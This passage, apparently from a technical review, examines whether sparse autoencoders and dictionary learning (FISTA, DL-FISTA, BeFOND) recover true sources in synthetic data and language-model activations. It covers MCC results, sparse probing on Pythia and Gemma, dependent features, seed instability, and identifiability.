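- The true mixing matrix shows whether the sources are recoverable at all.
- A dictionary learned by alternating between FISTA and updates of the columns, a method they call DL-FISTA, shows what learning can achieve without an encoder.
- The frozen decoder of a trained autoencoder shows what changes if only the encoder is replaced.

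### From 50 to 10,000 sources

With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the sources almost perfectly at every problem size from 50 to 10,000 sources, with an MCC of at least 0.95. DL-FISTA did well with a few hundred sources, but its MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000. When FISTA replaced an autoencoder's encoder, the MCC generally stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. At 5,000 sources, the learned dictionary columns had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, for both the autoencoders and DL-FISTA. The columns had the right lengths, so the error was in their directions.

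With the true dictionary, the paper reports an MCC of 0.95 for familiar combinations, but its conclusion gives the figure for held-out combinations, which is at least 0.83. FISTA with the true dictionary involves no training, so new combinations should hardly matter. The difference may come from how MCC is measured, because nearly half of the sources are never active in the held-out data, and a source that never varies has no defined correlation with its estimate.

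The main text also says that the ratio p/m stayed fixed as m grew, but the reported results make this doubtful. For uncorrelated sources of equal variance, the best linear estimate typically has a correlation of about √(p/m) with each source. At 10,000 sources, a linear readout trained on the true source values had an MCC of only 0.07. This fits the roughly 140 dimensions that the paper's rule of thumb, 2k ln(m/k), would give, not the 4,700 that would result from keeping the ratio used for 100 sources.

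The small amount of training data is a more serious problem. According to the appendix captions, this whole sweep used 5,000 training observations. With ten active sources per observation, each of 10,000 sources is active only about five times. A dictionary with 10,000 columns could use a separate column for each observation, scaled to unit length, and so reconstruct every training observation with a single active source.

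No dictionary could do better on the training objective than the memorising one. If the columns have unit length, the triangle inequality gives |D ŝ| ≤ |ŝ₁| + … + |ŝ_m|, so any code that produces a vector of length |x| has a penalty of at least λ|x|. The memorising dictionary achieves this minimum, and the same argument covers solutions that trade some reconstruction error for a smaller penalty. At 5,000 sources or more, even a perfect optimiser could therefore return a wrong dictionary. We can't infer from the results at these sizes how well dictionary learning would work with more data, such as the billions of observations available from a language model.

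### What happens with 100 sources

The experiments with 100 sources in 47 dimensions are more informative because the amount of data is not the limiting factor. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training observations to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 observations, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1. The observations therefore contained enough information to find the dictionary, but training the autoencoders did not recover it.

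The sparsity penalty may be part of the reason. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the autoencoders with a penalty weight of 0.0001 but ran FISTA with a weight of 0.1. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90% of their units, although only ten of the 100 sources were active. Without a real limit on the number of active units, any dictionary whose columns span the 47 dimensions can reconstruct every observation. They tried other penalty weights for FISTA, and none rescued the frozen dictionaries, but changing FISTA's penalty can't repair a dictionary learned under a weak one.

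TopK limits the number of active units directly, and its dictionary was much better. Its columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on held-out combinations. But only about half of the sources the TopK encoder selected were correct. By the paper's own criterion, good columns with a low MCC mean that the encoder is at fault, so inference is the larger problem for TopK with 100 sources. The paper mentions this exception but leaves it out of its headline conclusion. Elsewhere in the appendix, it calls the encoder the bottleneck and says that replacing it "consistently" improves the results.

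A smaller experiment shows how an encoder can fail for lack of the right training examples. Change the third column of the running matrix to (−1, −1), and let two of the three non-negative sources be active at a time. Then

x₁ = s₁ − s₃ and x₂ = s₂ − s₃.

Each pair of sources now produces observations in its own region of the plane, so the source values are recoverable. For example, x = (0, −1) can only come from (1, 0, 1). But if sources 1 and 3 are never active together in training, the training data contains no observations from inside their region and doesn't determine the encoder's output there. FISTA solves the problem for each x separately, so it doesn't depend on earlier examples.

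Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder let it recover the sources almost perfectly for pairs seen in training. But it still explained every observation from the held-out pair by sources that had occurred together in training, so the extra layer did not help with new combinations.

### Probing language models

The researchers tested their method on real activations using sparse probing. They trained a simple classifier to predict a label, such as the topic of a news article, from the estimated source values, and compared it with a classifier trained on the raw activations. They did this for eight text datasets and two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

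| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, mean accuracy | Gemma-2-2B, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Its lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points on each model. For Pythia, with 1,000 test texts per dataset, that is about 14 texts out of 8,000, hardly larger than the variation between seeds. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, so they are a poor guide to how a fully trained autoencoder would perform.

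The caption of the Pythia table wrongly attributes the results to Gemma. The paper's corrigendum covers only the Gemma table, where it replaces standard deviations with standard errors, adds the missing ones and corrects the highlighting. The paper also claims that autoencoder codes never beat raw activations, but on one Gemma dataset they did, by 94.62% to 94.55%, a difference well within the error.

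None of these accuracies measures source recovery, because nobody knows the true sources. A classifier can combine many inputs, so it can predict a label well even if no single input corresponds to a source. The raw activations do almost as well as DL-FISTA without any source separation. In the simulations with 10,000 sources, the linear readout had an MCC of 0.07 but could still predict whether source 1 was above ½ with an AUC of about 0.93. The AUC is the probability that the readout ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The probing test also doesn't withhold any combinations of sources, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark for natural text does.

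### Poor inference can produce a poor dictionary

Replacing the encoder after training tests whether the finished dictionary is good enough, but it doesn't show why the dictionary went wrong. During training, the decoder's gradient is proportional to (x − D ŝ)ŝᵀ, so each column changes only when the encoder activates its unit, and the change depends on which other units are active. If the encoder picks the wrong sources, training therefore updates the wrong columns.

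The limits of the encoder can cause errors in the dictionary, as they did for the ReLU autoencoder in the previous section that represented voice 3 as voices 1 and 2 speaking together. Its unit 3 is always inactive, so replacing that unit's column with any other would not change the training loss. The loss therefore does not determine the column (1,1), even though the recordings do.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general terms in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They accept that better inference on a finished dictionary is not enough, but point out that errors in inference also spoil the dictionary during learning. Their alternative, BeFOND, has no encoder. It treats each source as on or off and repeatedly updates the probability that each one is on. When one source explains part of x, the evidence for sources with overlapping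 columns falls. They also prove that a one-layer encoder can't compute these probabilities exactly. If the sources are independent and 0/1, and the observations contain Gaussian noise, no function of a single weighted sum gives the correct probability for a source whose column overlaps another without being parallel to it.

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is trained. With ordinary gradient descent, the column of a rare source improves slowly because it is seldom updated, so BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate. On synthetic data, Vafaii and colleagues report more accurate dictionaries than with standard autoencoders, and the advantage grows as the columns overlap more. Removing the interactions between overlapping sources made recovery worse, which supports the claim that inference matters during training. On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND matched the probing scores of published JumpReLU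 autoencoders after about 6 million training tokens, compared with their 8 billion. But this is again a test of prediction, with no known sources to compare against.

One result from Barin-Pacela and colleagues fits this account well. With 100 sources, they used the autoencoders' decoders as starting points for DL-FISTA. The TopK dictionary improved from an MCC of 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates, while a random dictionary needed about 50 rounds to get there. The worse dictionaries from ReLU and JumpReLU reached the same final MCC as a random start. So the wrong dictionaries could be corrected once FISTA replaced the encoder during learning. This doesn't prove that the encoder was the only cause, since the penalty weight changed too. David Klindt is an author of both studies and of the earlier work on the amortisation gap, so the three are not fully independent.

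### Are the sources in activations independent?

A better training method can find the true dictionary only if the data determine it. The ICA theorem guarantees that they do only if the sources are independent, and that assumption is doubtful for neural network activations.

Some features of text are dependent by definition. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a general feature, "starts with the letter L", and a specific one, the token "lion". Suppose each is a 0/1 source, and their columns in the mixing matrix are (1,0) and (0,1). Since "lion" starts with L, the second source is never active without the first, so the only possible observations are (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1).

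A dictionary with the columns (1,0) and (1,1) fits these observations just as well. Its first source stands for words other than "lion" that start with L, and its second for "lion". No amount of data can distinguish the two dictionaries, and sparsity favours this one because it never needs more than one active source at a time. If the sources were independent, (0,1) would sometimes occur and rule this dictionary out. Training can therefore work as intended and still return a source for "starts with L" that is inactive on "lion".

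Mencattini and colleagues study a different kind of dependence, in the vision model DINOv2, which divides an image into patches and produces one activation vector x for each. A standard autoencoder sums the loss over patches, so shuffling them doesn't change the total. In probabilistic terms, summing the loss amounts to a prior under which each patch's sources are independent of its neighbours'.

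Real images violate this prior because an object usually covers several patches. The researchers found that a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. They argue that ignoring this dependence helps to fragment visual concepts, so that different units respond to different parts of the same object.

Their modified autoencoder estimates one set of source values that should vary smoothly across the image and another for local details. On synthetic images with TopK, it had a higher MCC than the standard autoencoder in all 300 comparisons, even though it reconstructed the activations less well. On DINOv2, where there are no true sources to check against, the units became better aligned with human labels. A score for how well single units detect labelled objects rose from 57.5 to 65.4.

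This dependence is consistent with the ICA theorem, which concerns the distribution of a single x and requires the sources within that x to be independent of one another. Sources can meet this condition and still persist from one patch to the next, as the voices that kept their state for several moments did. The "lion" example is a more serious problem for the theorem's assumptions because the dependence occurs within one observation.

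### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If the data and the training method determined the dictionary, repeating the training should give the same columns. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 units, on Pythia-160M activations from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed for the initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then matched the units one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder columns.

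Only 42% of the units were shared between training runs. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear explanations, so a unit can be interpretable without being reproducible. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which is not convex and has many local optima.

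In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 96 seeds on GPT-2. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable units, reappeared in at most 5%. As the training data increased to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. The unstable units were active less often and contributed less to reconstruction. As a group, they spanned much the same lower-dimensional space in every run, which suggests that different runs used different dictionary columns to represent the same part of the activations.

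Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on absolute values were far more stable, with fewer than 1% of units unstable, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Agreement between runs doesn't make a dictionary correct. Minimising the sum of absolute values can give the wrong columns, as in the earlier example with two Laplace sources, and every successful run could agree on them.

### Not identifiable, or not found?

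Disagreement between seeds has at least two possible explanations. Several dictionaries may fit the distribution of x equally well, as in the "lion" example, in which case no method can choose between them without further assumptions. Or only one dictionary may fit, and training fails to find it. Comparing seeds alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because under both we would expect different starting points to give different results.

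Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic test that helps to distinguish dictionary failures from inference failures. It has 100 true columns in 32 dimensions, of which 80 are generic and 20 lie in one plane. Each observation is the sum of eight randomly chosen columns. TopK autoencoders found the 80 generic columns almost perfectly with every seed, but a column from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues call the columns in the plane non-identifiable as individual units.

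In the sense of the ICA theorem, however, this would be the wrong description, because the data determine columns that the autoencoders failed to find. If each source were active independently with probability 8%, the theorem would determine all 100 columns, because it only requires that no two are collinear. The test fixes the number of active sources at eight, so they are not quite independent, but the columns can still be recovered from the data. About 34% of observations contain exactly one of the 20 columns in the plane. Once we know the other 80 columns, we can subtract their contribution from each of these observations, which leaves one of the 20 columns. Over many observations, the remainders form 20 distinct points. Gerasimov and colleagues used a similar method to recover some of the columns, by clustering the remainders.

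In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use "identifiable" in yet another sense. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and source values. Researchers can test for this without knowing the true sources. But a model whose dictionary is determined by the data would fail this test if the runs stopped at different local optima, so a failure doesn't show that the data are ambiguous.

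Nelson and colleagues also prove that two encoders can agree on the dictionary and still disagree on the source values. With the running matrix, for example, one could encode x = (1,2) as (1, 2, 0) and the other as (0, 1, 1). They therefore require the columns to satisfy a restricted isometry property, but only for combinations that can arise from two source vectors in the data, which makes the condition checkable. Like Theis and colleagues, they also require enough variety in which sources occur together. Their modified TopK autoencoders reconstructed the activations better and agreed more closely between runs than the standard version.

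Both explanations remain possible for language models. Some of the disagreement between runs probably comes from training, since changing the activation function or training for longer changes how much they agree. Some may come from dependent sources, because several dictionaries can then fit equally well. A method that found the same dictionary from every starting point would solve the first problem, but that dictionary could still include a feature such as "words starting with L other than lion".
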